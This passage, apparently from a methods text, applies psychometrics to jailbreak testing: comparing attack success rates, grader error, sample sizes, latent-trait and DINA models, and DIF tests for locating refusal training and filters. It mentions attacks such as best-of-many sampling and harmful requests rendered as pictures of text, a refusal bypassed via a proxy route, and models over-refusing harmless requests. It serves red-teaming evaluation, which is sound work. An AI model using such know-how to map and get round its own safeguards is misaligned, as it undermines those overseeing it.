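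Filters can be inconsistent, and a block can look like a technical fault. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a filter run by the Chinese company Moonshot rejected encyclopedia text with a generic error code. It let one prompt through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. Refusals can also depend on the access route. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's own interface refused 20 questions about company finances, but the same model answered all 20 through another company's proxy. Testers should therefore record the exact error code, route and date of each attempt, and repeat at least some of the blocked requests.

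### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities that make sense to compare. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately, which depends mostly on the requests and the grader.

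Jailbreak studies often break the first condition by allowing different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests and another on 31 percent, against the same model. The first attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

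1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 98 percent.

Suppose that in two deployments, each attempt at any request has a 5 percent chance of success. A tester who makes one attempt per request on the first will report a success rate of about 5 percent. Another tester, who makes 20 attempts per request on the second and counts a request as broken if any of them works, will report about 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). The second deployment will look about 13 times as vulnerable, although the two are identical.

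Giving every request the same number of attempts makes the comparison fair, but it can still hide the structure the analyst is looking for. The next table shows what happens when every request gets ten attempts against the invented stack from the previous section.

| | Subject X | Subject Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A, one attempt | 80% | 8% |
| Attack B, one attempt | 20% | 2% |
| Ratio of A to B | 4 | 4 |
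| Attack A, best of ten | almost 100% | 57% |
| Attack B, best of ten | 89% | 18% |
| Ratio of A to B | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The scoring rule has removed the constant ratio that was the evidence for two separate safeguards. Repeated sampling can also change how many latent traits a model appears to need, as discussed in the next section.

The effect of repetition also depends on how vulnerability is spread over the requests. If every request in a cell has a 10 percent chance of success, 20 attempts at each will break 88 percent of them. If one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, the single-attempt rate is still 10 percent, but 20 attempts will break only 10 percent of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in two older Llama models. Making the output more random left the single-attempt rate at about 20 percent over most of the range, but raised the best-of-49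 rate because more requests had a small chance of success. In another of their tests, trying each plain request 50 times, with no jailbreak, succeeded on 83 percent of them.

The single-attempt rate is usually the better main measure for locating safeguards, because the formulas for both arrangements describe single attempts. A tester who makes several attempts should record the outcome of each. Chouldechova and colleagues found that others often cannot repair a comparison later because the published records lack this detail.

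### How grading can create a pattern

A grader makes two kinds of error. Let r be the true breach rate in a cell, t the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and e the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. On average the reported rate is

t × r + e × (1 − r).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that reported rates can mislead even when the grader is equally accurate on two systems. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50 percent and the grader is right about 80 percent of each system's responses, yet the reported rates are 46 and 60 percent. This happens if t and e are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system but 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook treats such a difference as related to differential item functioning, because the same item measures the two systems differently.

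Grading errors can also distort a profile when their rates are the same in every cell. Suppose a grader with t = 0.9 and e = 0.05 scores single attempts on the invented stack. The true rates of 80, 20, 8 and 2 percent become about 73, 22, 12 and 7 percent. Attack A now appears 3.3 times as successful as B on subject X but only 1.8 times on subject Y, so the stack fails the ratio test even though the true ratio is 4 on both subjects. The lowest cell is distorted most, because almost three-quarters of its reported breaches are false alarms. An analyst who knows t and e for a cell can recover the true rate as (reported rate − e) / (t − e), but has to measure both on responses like the ones in that cell.

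Recent work shows that grading error varies with the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with 6,642 human labels, covering several attacks on four models. In a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the graders did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy depended on the attack, the model and the subject, and an attack's effect on accuracy differed between models. For plain requests, one grader correctly judged 45 percent of one model's answers and 58 percent of another's. In one comparison, an attack that generates many answers and counts as successful if any of them is flagged as harmful had the highest success rate before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

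*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports more favorable results than *A Coin Flip for Safety*. It compared six graders on the same two sets of human-labeled answers, and the best one agreed with the human labels on 92 percent of the first set and 95 percent of the second. Much of the difference between the papers is probably due to selection, because the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the easy refusals. Even so, one widely used grader in Mu's comparison was 86 percent accurate on the second set, but only 65 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful. These figures are averages over several attack families, so a tester cannot use them to correct a single cell.

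The MLCommons benchmark shows that a grader's error rates on one sample may not hold for another. On 859 labeled responses, its grader missed 16.4 percent of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. If those rates held everywhere, even a system that never gave a harmful answer would have a reported harmful rate of 37.9 percent. The benchmark's reported rate under attack was half that, so the error rates cannot hold for all of its responses. The labeled sample may have contained fewer plain refusals. Maple and colleagues also dropped one category of attack because of a limitation in the grader, so the profile omits that category.

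Graders are inconsistent as well as biased. In the seven-safeguard experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 6,474 pairs of identical calls to one grader, with its randomness setting at zero. In 4.7 percent of the pairs, the grader gave one verdict of breach and one of no breach, so two safeguards that let through the same answer could have received different marks. The researchers then called the grader five times on each distinct answer and used the majority verdict wherever that answer appeared.

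The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A language model used as a grader has refusal training too, and it may refuse to discuss the answers that matter most. Of the 240 cases, 197 came from the most successful attack, and a second grader from another developer classed 152 of those as breaches. Recording the grader's refusals as safe outcomes would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each affected safeguard. The safeguard that blocked nearly everything had no such cases under that attack, because few answers reached the grader. The mistake would therefore have understated the gap between the weak safeguards and the strong one.

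These refusals can depend on the harm category too. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), the grading model's safety layer blocked about 1 percent of inputs. Among inputs that the researchers could assign to a category, it blocked almost 5 percent of those for nudity and almost none of those for gambling. The counts were small, but a gap like this would lower the reported rate in one column of a failure profile without changing the others.

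Mu used a grading model without refusal training to reduce the problem. Researchers can also mark these cases as missing and report the success rate twice, counting them all as safe and then all as harmful. Agreement among several automated graders is less reassuring than it seems, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the graders were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. A human who does not know which safeguard or attack produced an answer should check a sample from each cell. Alotaibi and Ahmed had one person do this for 618 mostly difficult responses. That person called 494 of them breaches, while the automated graders called 402, so the published success rates may be too low.

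### Floors, saturation and the size of a cell

A tester learns little about the structure of the safeguards from a cell where almost no attack succeeds (a floor) or almost every attack succeeds (saturation). Zero breaches in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of 3 percent or of one in a million, and those rates would fit very different models of the safeguards. In a saturated column, the tester cannot tell which attack is stronger.

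On the logit scale, the standard error of a rate p estimated from n independent attempts is about 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)). With 100 attempts, that is 0.2 if the true rate is 50 percent and 1.0 if it is 1 percent, so each attempt gives about a twenty-fifth as much information at the lower rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly defended model as their main target because breach rates near zero leave the correlations between safeguards undefined.

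The test set should include attacks ranging from weak to strong, so that some succeed about half the time against each deployment. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook proposes a bank of attacks whose difficulty testers have already measured on other systems. Choosing attacks after seeing how well they work on the deployment being tested would bias that deployment's profile.

A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed in each of two cells to detect a difference between their true rates, p₁ and p₂:

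n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 10 percent from 20 percent, each cell needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 attempts. Telling 40 from 60 percent takes about 95 attempts per cell, and telling 1 from 2 percent takes about 2,300. Interactions need more attempts. In the previous section, 180 attempts per cell put the invented stack's interaction two standard errors from zero, which gives only an even chance of detecting it, and raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 350.

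Published benchmarks are often much smaller. With 24 requests in a cell, a tester could reliably distinguish a true rate of 10 percent only from rates of about 43 percent or higher. For violent crime, the MLCommons benchmark reports an unsafe-response rate of 1.56 percent on plain requests, or 3 of 192 responses across all eight systems. A failure profile needs results by category for each system, which Maple and colleagues do not publish because they cannot yet give adequate margins of error.

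The formula assumes independent attempts, but repeated attempts on the same request are correlated. Suppose a cell contains 40 requests with five attempts each, and outcomes on the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 attempts then give only as much precision as about 67 independent ones (200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). Zhu and colleagues account for this correlation in their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios instead of single prompts.

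The crossed design recovers some of this precision when the tester compares attacks or deployments, because each request serves as its own control. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one safeguard lowered the success rate from 74 to 65 percent, and the margins of error for the two rates overlapped slightly. The researchers then matched the attempts request by request. In 43 pairs the attack succeeded only without the safeguard, and in 15 it succeeded only with it. If the safeguard had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 times in 10,000. Each request appears in three pairs, so this figure somewhat overstates the evidence.

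A full design crosses five attack families plus the unaltered form with five harm categories, which makes 30 cells. At 200 attempts per cell, the tester has to grade 6,000 responses for each deployment, not counting any harmless requests. If that is too many, it is probably better to drop attack families than to make fewer attempts per cell, since the ratio test needs only two attacks and two subjects.

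## Fitting latent-trait models and counting dimensions

With the responses collected, an analyst can ask how many latent traits it takes to explain the differences between deployments. The number of traits is a poor guide to the number of safeguards. For example, adding a filter to refusal training does not necessarily add a second trait. Three recent studies of AI safety tests also found different numbers of traits.

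### Models with several traits

The basic item response model gives each deployment a single θ. Multidimensional item response theory gives it several. With two traits, the usual form is

P(safe) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d).

Each item has a discrimination for each trait, a₁ and a₂, and a constant d that makes a safe response more or less likely overall. If a₂ is zero, the item depends only on θ₁. Many items depend on both. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks prompt by prompt, cites a question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. The question tests for age bias, but the model also has to keep track of who is who.

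In an exploratory fit, every item may depend on every trait, and the software looks for the values that best match the responses. The solution is not unique, because

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂)(θ₁ + θ₂) + ½(a₁ − a₂)(θ₁ − θ₂).

An exploratory fit can show that one trait is too few, but it can't determine what the traits are. For example, θ₁ might look like the strength of refusal training and θ₂ like the strength of a filter. A model that used their sum and difference as its traits would predict exactly the same responses, but those traits would look like overall safety and a preference for one kind of safeguard.

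In a confirmatory fit, the analyst decides beforehand which items depend on which trait and sets the other discriminations to zero. This removes the ambiguity. For a failure profile, the analyst could assign one trait to each attack family, or one to each harm category, and see which version predicts better. The traits may still correlate. The analyst names each trait after the items assigned to it, so a trait called "encoding" is only whatever the encoding items have in common.

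### How analysts count dimensions

Papers call a latent trait a dimension or a factor. One way to count dimensions starts with the correlations between items, which show whether deployments that respond safely to one item also tend to respond safely to another. Each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix measures the variation along one of a set of uncorrelated directions, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of items. One large eigenvalue and many small ones are the classic sign of a single dimension. For example, if every pair of 100 items correlates at 0.3, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7 and the other 99 are 0.7 each.

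Chance also produces some large eigenvalues, especially when there are more items than deployments. Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, compares the eigenvalues of the real data with those of random data of the same size. The analyst keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue exceeds nearly all of those from the random data at the same rank.

Another approach is to hide some responses, fit the model to the rest, and use log-loss to measure how well it predicts the hidden ones. Log-loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the response that occurred. Lower is better, and guessing 50 percent every time gives 0.69. Extra dimensions that capture only noise in the fitted data will not reduce the log-loss on the hidden responses.

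### Three counts that disagree

Stewart and colleagues used the predictive approach on the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items from a public leaderboard. Two language models had graded each answer, and the researchers counted it as safe only if both gave it the top mark. In each of five random splits, they hid a fifth of the responses. The best one-dimensional model had an average log-loss of 0.322, while a confirmatory model with three factors reached 0.258 and did better in all five splits. Its factors were for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The drop in log-loss means that the typical probability given to the actual response rose from about 72 to 77 percent.

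The ordinary two-parameter model with one trait did much worse, at 0.470, but the fitting procedure probably missed its best parameter values. A special case of that model, with equal discriminations, scored 0.330 and also fitted the training data better. This makes 0.322 the fairer baseline.

Much of the gain seems to come from the copyright items. Their factor correlated at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two, which correlated with each other at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it, rather than on whether it judges the request harmful. The separate dimension therefore probably reflects missing knowledge, and no filter is needed to explain it. When the researchers removed these items, two factors still predicted better than one in all five splits, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. The baseline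 was again the ordinary two-parameter model, so imperfect fitting might account for some of this gain.

A filter that covers only some subjects should make harm categories behave like separate dimensions. Stewart and colleagues fitted a model with one factor for each of HarmBench's seven categories. Its log-loss was 0.255, hardly better than that of a three-factor model, and the three-factor model scored better on measures that penalize extra parameters. The data therefore give little reason to prefer a division by subject over one by the form of the request.

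Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied a broader set of behaviors. They fitted a separate one-trait model to each of eight benchmarks, giving each of 134 language models eight ability estimates. They then looked for factors behind those estimates. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness combines three tests of harmful requests with one test of harmless requests. The harmless-request test scored in the opposite direction because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.01 with truthfulness and 0.65 with contextual harm.

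The researchers' criteria gave different numbers of factors. One version of parallel analysis gave three and another gave two, while a standard fit index passed its customary threshold at three. They also fitted exploratory models directly to the 5,055 items. Prediction of held-out models improved with each added dimension up to four, the most they tried, but by less each time. A criterion that penalizes extra parameters was best at two. A permutation test allowed up to 22, which they attribute to having far more items than models. They regard the evidence for at least two dimensions as firm and the evidence for a third as weaker.

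The factors may also reflect how the benchmarks were graded. Each benchmark came with its own grading method, and the factors correspond to types of grader. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm are the only two graded by matching strings of text. A language model graded all four that define refusal strictness, and other automated scorers graded the two for truthfulness. Differences in the models' behavior may still be the main cause, but this design cannot separate them from differences between graders. Regrading all the answers with one method would help separate the two.

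In the third study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a single dominant factor. They tested 61 configurations of commercial models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The same prompts recur in every language, so the study comes closer to a crossed design than the other two. They collected ten responses per prompt, about 1.9 million in all, and used one language model to grade them. The largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest. They applied a common rule that a ratio above 3 is evidence of one dimension, and concluded that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which they call borderline.

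| | Stewart and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Zhang, Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-takers | 81 models | 134 models | 61 configurations of 16 models |
| Items | Harmful requests, a quarter of them about copyright | Harmful requests, harmless requests and factual questions | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| Grading | Two language models, both must give the top mark | A different method for each benchmark | One language model |
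| Main test | Prediction of hidden responses | Variance explained, index of fit, parallel analysis | Ratio of the two largest eigenvalues |
| Dimensions | More than one | Two or three | One on MultiJail, borderline on XSafety |

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A test that includes factual questions, or copyrighted texts that a model may not have memorized, will naturally need more dimensions than one made up of harmful requests. The ratio rule is also lenient. Suppose that a test has two equally large groups of items, each measuring its own factor equally well, and that the factors have a correlation of φ. With many items, the ratio of the two largest eigenvalues is approximately

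(1 + φ) / (1 − φ).

A ratio of 3 corresponds to φ = 0.5, so two factors with any higher correlation are counted as one. The factors for direct and embedded requests on HarmBench, which correlate at 0.785, would give a ratio of about 8.3, higher than MultiJail's 7.37. Both datasets could therefore have the same structure, even though one study reports that a second factor improves prediction and the other reports that the first factor dominates.

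A one-dimensional model can also look successful when nobody has compared it with a multidimensional one. A single trait estimated from all the items will usually follow the total score closely, even if the items measure several things. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one trait to each of six benchmarks, including HarmBench, and the estimated traits ranked AI models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. That agreement is therefore weak evidence that each benchmark measures only one thing.

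### Noise from single responses

Part of the disagreement may come from how many responses each study collected per prompt. A model that samples its answers at random may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Zhang, Patel and colleagues simulated responses driven by a single factor. With one response per prompt, the first principal component captured only 24 percent of the variance. Averaging ten responses per prompt raised this to 73 percent, and averaging thirty raised it to more than 85 percent.

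A rough calculation shows why. If the true differences between configurations have variance S and the randomness of a single response adds variance N, the true differences account for a share S / (S + N/k) of the variance in averages of k responses. That share is 24 percent at k = 1, so N is about 3.2 times S. The formula predicts 76 percent for ten responses and 90 percent for thirty, close to the simulated figures.

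An analyst who saw 24 percent in real data might conclude that safety has many dimensions when it has only one. The noise also adds to every eigenvalue, which pulls their ratios toward 1. The researchers collected only one response per prompt for XSafety, so noise may explain some of the fall from 7.37 to 3.31, along with the different prompts. Noise is less likely to explain Stewart and colleagues' result, because a second factor that fit only noise could not predict hidden responses.

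Unlike the best-of-ten scoring in the previous section, averaging preserves the constant ratios that a stack can produce.

### Why a dimension is not a layer

Latent traits describe differences between deployments, so a filter that every deployment in the pool shares will not show up as a dimension, even if it blocks most of the attempts that fail. If the filter lets through a share f of attempts at a given item, it multiplies the breach rate on that item by f in every deployment, and the item looks harder to break in the fitted model.

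The table gives this case and three others, all invented for illustration.

| Pool of deployments | Dimensions that appear |
|---|---|
| Refusal training varies and all run the same filter | One |
| Refusal training and filters vary independently | Two |
| Those with better refusal training also have better filters | One |
| None has a filter, and each developer's training neglects different subjects | Several |

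Real pools may often resemble the third row, since a company that invests in one safeguard will often invest in others. The fourth row is also realistic. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two Qwen models and found that safety training can strengthen resistance much more on some subjects than on others. If developers leave gaps on different subjects, a single kind of safeguard produces several dimensions.

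Published pools contain few comparisons that would separate the layers. Stewart and colleagues' list of 81 entries includes two IBM Granite models, each with and without an added guard. Those two guarded entries have little influence on any dimension, and outsiders don't know what filters were running on most of the commercial models.

Researchers who test AI agents have the same problem with scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and recover from errors. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook warns that if scaffolds contribute to the variation in scores, a model's estimated ability partly reflects its scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites work in which one model's score on a programming benchmark varied by up to 30 percentage points between scaffolds. This difference could be seen because the same model had been tested with several scaffolds. Someone analyzing jailbreaks likewise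 needs deployments that share a model but have different filters, or share filters but have different models.

### One refusal direction or several

Zhang, Patel and colleagues support their single factor by citing Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. Researchers find a refusal direction by taking the model's average activations at a given point in the model for prompts it should refuse and subtracting the average for harmless prompts. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

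*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicates this picture. It calculates 11 such directions, each from a different set of prompts, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The sets covered several kinds of harmful request, incomplete questions, and tasks that the model cannot perform. In Google's Gemma model, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, but several pairs were close to 0. The directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

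Even so, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Removing directions revealed clearer differences between them. Without the safety direction, most refusals of harmful requests disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete or impossible requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular subjects and styles.

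For harmful requests, then, the evidence supports a shared mechanism fairly well, and most of the separate mechanisms seem to concern other kinds of refusal. Zhang, Patel and colleagues acknowledge work that found secondary directions. But neither finding is enough to determine the number of latent traits, because a direction describes how one model's activations change from prompt to prompt, while a trait describes how deployments differ. If every model had one refusal direction but each developer had trained it to respond to different subjects, a table of responses would still show several traits. Conversely, models with many separate mechanisms would show one trait if training always strengthened them together. A refusal direction also provides no information about a filter outside the model, and Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested hosted commercial models that may have had one.

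### When every safeguard has to fail

All three studies fitted models that add up their traits and convert the sum into a probability. Statisticians call such a model compensatory when it has several traits, because a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. This suits a stack of safeguards in one respect, since a good filter can make up for weak refusal training, but the formula goes wrong when a safeguard is weak or absent.

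Suppose 20 percent of attacks succeed against an AI model with no filter, which is −1.39 on the logit scale. A compensatory model could assign a very poor filter a trait value low enough to add 3 to this figure, raising the predicted breach rate to σ(1.61), or 83 percent. A real filter that blocks nothing leaves the rate at 20 percent. The product formula for a stack gets this right because the share of requests that a filter lets through cannot exceed 1. An analyst who fits a compensatory model to stacks may need an extra dimension just to absorb such errors.

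A conjunctive model requires several conditions to hold at once. Educational testers use such models for cognitive diagnosis, which means working out which skills a pupil has mastered rather than placing the pupil on a scale. In the DINA model (short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate"), a common example, a pupil needs every skill a question requires, and other skills can't make up for a missing one. Each question has two error rates, one for slips by pupils who have all the required skills and one for lucky guesses by pupils who don't.

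For jailbreaks, the "skill" is a gap in the defenses, since a request gets through only if every safeguard that could stop it is missing. The analyst draws up a table, called a Q-matrix, which lists the safeguards that could stop each probe. The model is then

P(request gets through) = 1 − s if the deployment lacks every safeguard that could stop the probe, and g otherwise.

Here s is the chance that an attack fails even though no safeguard blocks it, perhaps because the model misunderstood the request, and g is the chance that an attack gets past a safeguard that should have stopped it.

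Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, worked out when data can determine all the quantities in a DINA model. Translated to safeguards, there are three conditions:

- For each safeguard, at least one probe must be such that only this safeguard could stop it.
- Each safeguard must be able to stop at least three of the probes.
- After setting aside one single-safeguard probe for each safeguard, no two safeguards may have the same pattern of "yes" and "no" across the remaining probes.

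Five probes are enough for refusal training and a text-only filter. The following set is illustrative.

| Probe | Could refusal training stop it? | Could the filter stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request as a picture of text | Yes | No |
| Another harmful request as a picture of text | Yes | No |
| Harmless request on a subject the filter blocks | No | Yes |
| Plain harmful request | Yes | Yes |
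| Another plain harmful request | Yes | Yes |

If the conditions fail, more data will not help. Gu and Xu simulated a test of ten questions on two skills. One question required only the first skill, one required only the second, and the other eight required both, so the test violated the third condition. Even with 100,000 test-takers, two sets of estimates fitted the data equally well. One gave the two single-skill questions guessing rates of 20 percent each, and the other gave 32 and 5 percent. For jailbreaks, these would be the rates at which attacks get past each safeguard, so an analyst could not tell whether the two safeguards failed equally often or one failed about six times as often as the other.

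The first condition is the hardest to meet. A picture of text tests trained refusal alone if the filter cannot read images. Probes that only the filter could stop are harder to find, because refusal training can respond to anything the model reads. The harmless request in the table is such a probe only if the model would reliably answer it, and a cautious model might refuse it.

The Q-matrix also contains much of what the analyst wanted to discover. Filling it in requires knowing what each component can read, and a wrong entry will produce a confident but wrong diagnosis. The analyst can instead estimate the Q-matrix from the responses, but the design must then meet further requirements. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) proves that an unknown Q-matrix cannot be recovered along with the model's other quantities if any skill matters for only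 one question.

Gu and Xu's theorem assumes that every combination of skills occurs among the test-takers. With two safeguards, the pool must include deployments with both, with neither, and with each one alone. A pool in which every deployment runs a filter fails this requirement, however good the probes are. The DINA model also treats a safeguard as either present or absent, which considerably simplifies trained refusal, since refusal varies by degree.

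### Small pools and related models

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions, whereas AI benchmarks have many questions and few test-takers. *Model or Scaffold?* cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues (2026) that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate the properties of questions well. If a question happens to separate the safer models from the rest perfectly, its discrimination has no finite best estimate, because a steeper curve always fits better.

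Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unstable such estimates are. They split their AI models into two halves, used one half to find the 25 most discriminating items of a benchmark, and checked those items in the other half. The items kept only 38 percent of their apparent discrimination on HarmBench and 28 percent on another benchmark. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward ordinary values raised these figures to 76 and 68 percent. Their exploratory statistical models needed up to about 25,000 parameters for the response patterns of 134 AI models, so they prefer to rely on the simpler analysis of eight scores.

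The effective number of test-takers can be even smaller because many models are closely related. The 61 configurations in the multilingual study came from 16 base models, each run at up to four randomness settings. These settings barely changed the estimated trait, which had a within-model correlation of 0.997. By the formula for correlated attempts in the previous section, the 61 configurations give about as much information on that trait as 16 independent ones. Zhang, Patel and colleagues refitted their model with one configuration per base model and got nearly the same ranking, but this does not show that 16 models are enough to count dimensions.

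One unusual model family can dominate such a pool. The 16 configurations of xAI's Grok gave unsafe responses to 5 to 28 percent of prompts, compared with 2 to 12 percent for the other four families. Any prompts that only Grok tended to answer would correlate with one another, which could account for part of the large first factor. Related models can also create extra dimensions. If one developer's models share a gap in their training data, the items that expose it will correlate and look like a trait.

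Good predictions don't fully rule this out. Stewart and colleagues held out individual responses rather than whole AI models, so the fitting data could have included a close relative's response to the same item. They say that more complex latent-trait models need validation beyond predictive fit when the AI models being tested are related, citing a 2026 article on open problems in benchmark measurement by Botter, who co-wrote the audit.

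Holding out a whole model family is a harder test than hiding responses at random. Zhang, Patel and colleagues did both, and found that their item response model improved predictions for developers already in the data but not for new ones. They scored each method by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen safe response as more likely to be safe than an unsafe one. When they hid responses at random, the item response model scored 0.939 and the best simple alternative scored 0.894. When they hid entire families, the item response model scored 0.834, lower than the 0.863 they got by looking up how often other models had responded safely to the same prompt in the same language.

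Jiang and colleagues recommend that analysts simulate responses from their fitted model and check whether their fitting procedure recovers the values they put in. For failure profiles, the simulated pool of AI models should have the same family structure as the real one, with the same few developers and near-duplicates. If a simulation with one trait and related AI models often yields two or three dimensions, the same count in the real data is not evidence of a second trait, let alone a second safeguard.

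## Testing whether items behave differently across systems

Counting dimensions treats all deployments as one pool. An analyst who knows something about each deployment, such as its developer or whether it runs a filter, can also group them and compare the groups item by item. If one group runs a biology filter, jailbreaks should succeed less often on biology items in that group. But a group that is safer in general will also do better on biology items, so a raw difference between the groups is not enough to show that the filter is responsible.

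Suppose an item has a = 1 and b = 0 for every deployment. If all the deployments in one group have θ = 1.25 and all those in another have θ = 0, the item will get safe responses 78 percent of the time in the first group and 50 percent in the second. This gap comes entirely from θ, and psychometricians call it impact. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a gap that remains between deployments with the same θ. DIF can exist even when the groups' average scores are equal, because items favoring opposite groups can cancel out in the total (Wallin and Huang, 2026, *Differential Item Functioning*).

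### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test, which Holland and Thayer introduced to educational testing in 1988, is a common test for differential item functioning (DIF). The analyst sorts the deployments into bands of similar ability, compares the groups within each band, and combines the results. The table gives invented counts for one item, with 20 deployments per cell and one response from each. We assume for now that the ability scores come from other items that the filter cannot affect.

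| Ability band | No filter | With filter | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 safe, 12 unsafe | 16 safe, 4 unsafe | (8 × 4) / (12 × 16) = 0.17 |
| High | 14 safe, 6 unsafe | 18 safe, 2 unsafe | (14 × 2) / (6 × 18) = 0.26 |

Let A and B be the safe and unsafe counts without a filter, C and D the safe and unsafe counts with one, and N the number of deployments in the band. The common odds ratio is

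α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N),

where each sum runs over the bands. Here it is (0.8 + 0.7) / (4.8 + 2.7) = 0.2. At a given level of ability, the odds of a safe response without the filter are a fifth of the odds with it.

ETS, the American testing organization, converts the odds ratio to a "delta" scale:

delta = −2.35 × ln(α).

For this item, delta is 3.78. A positive value means the item favors the focal group (the group under study), which here is the filtered deployments. According to Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, testers treat an absolute value below 1 as negligible and call DIF large if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. With a standard error of about 1.3, this item meets both conditions. But with only 80 deployments, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.2 to 6.4, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

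### Logistic regression and Lord's chi-square

Logistic regression uses each deployment's ability score directly, without bands. For each item, the analyst fits

logit P(safe) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃Gθ,

where G is 1 for filtered deployments and 0 for the others. If β₃ is zero, the groups differ by the same amount on the logit scale at every θ, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. If β₃ is not zero, the gap depends on θ and the DIF is non-uniform. The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF because it combines all the bands into one ratio.

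A real filter should produce non-uniform DIF. In the example, unsafe responses fall from 12 to 4 in the low band and from 6 to 2 in the high band. Both fall to a third, as the product formula for a stack predicts when a filter lets through one harmful answer in three. On the logit scale, however, the filter adds 1.79 in the low band and 1.35 in the high band, and it would add about 1.10 for a deployment that almost never fails. A negative β₃ may therefore indicate a separate layer, subject to the earlier caution about the choice of scale. The example is too small to detect this effect, because the difference between 1.79 and 1.35 has a standard error of about 1.1. Reaching two standard errors would take about 540 deployments in each of the four cells.

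For Lord's chi-square, the analyst fits an item response model in each group separately, puts the two sets of estimates on one scale, and compares them. For difficulty alone, the statistic is

χ² = (b₁ − b₂)² / (SE₁² + SE₂²).

If an item's difficulty is 1.2 without a filter and 0.2 with one, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4, χ² is 1 / 0.25 = 4.0, just above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 percent level. The full version of the test compares difficulty and discrimination together.

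Estimating each item separately in each group takes many test-takers. Maeda and Lu write that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds, if not thousands, per group for each item. The school tests they studied averaged 1,372 girls and 1,323 boys per item, far more than the number of deployments in any pool of AI systems.

### When the matching score absorbs the filter

The Mantel-Haenszel example assumed an ability score that the filter could not affect. In practice, analysts often match on the total score, which the filter also raises.

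Suppose a test has ten items, again with invented numbers. A deployment without a filter responds safely to each item half the time. A deployment with the same weights and a filter has the same rate on items the filter doesn't cover. On covered items, the filter adds 2 on the logit scale, which raises the rate to 88 percent. The table shows the approximate results of comparing filtered deployments with unfiltered ones that have the same total score.

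| | Filter covers 2 of 10 items | Filter covers 8 of 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the filtered deployment | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Safe rate per item of an unfiltered deployment with that score | 58% | 80% |
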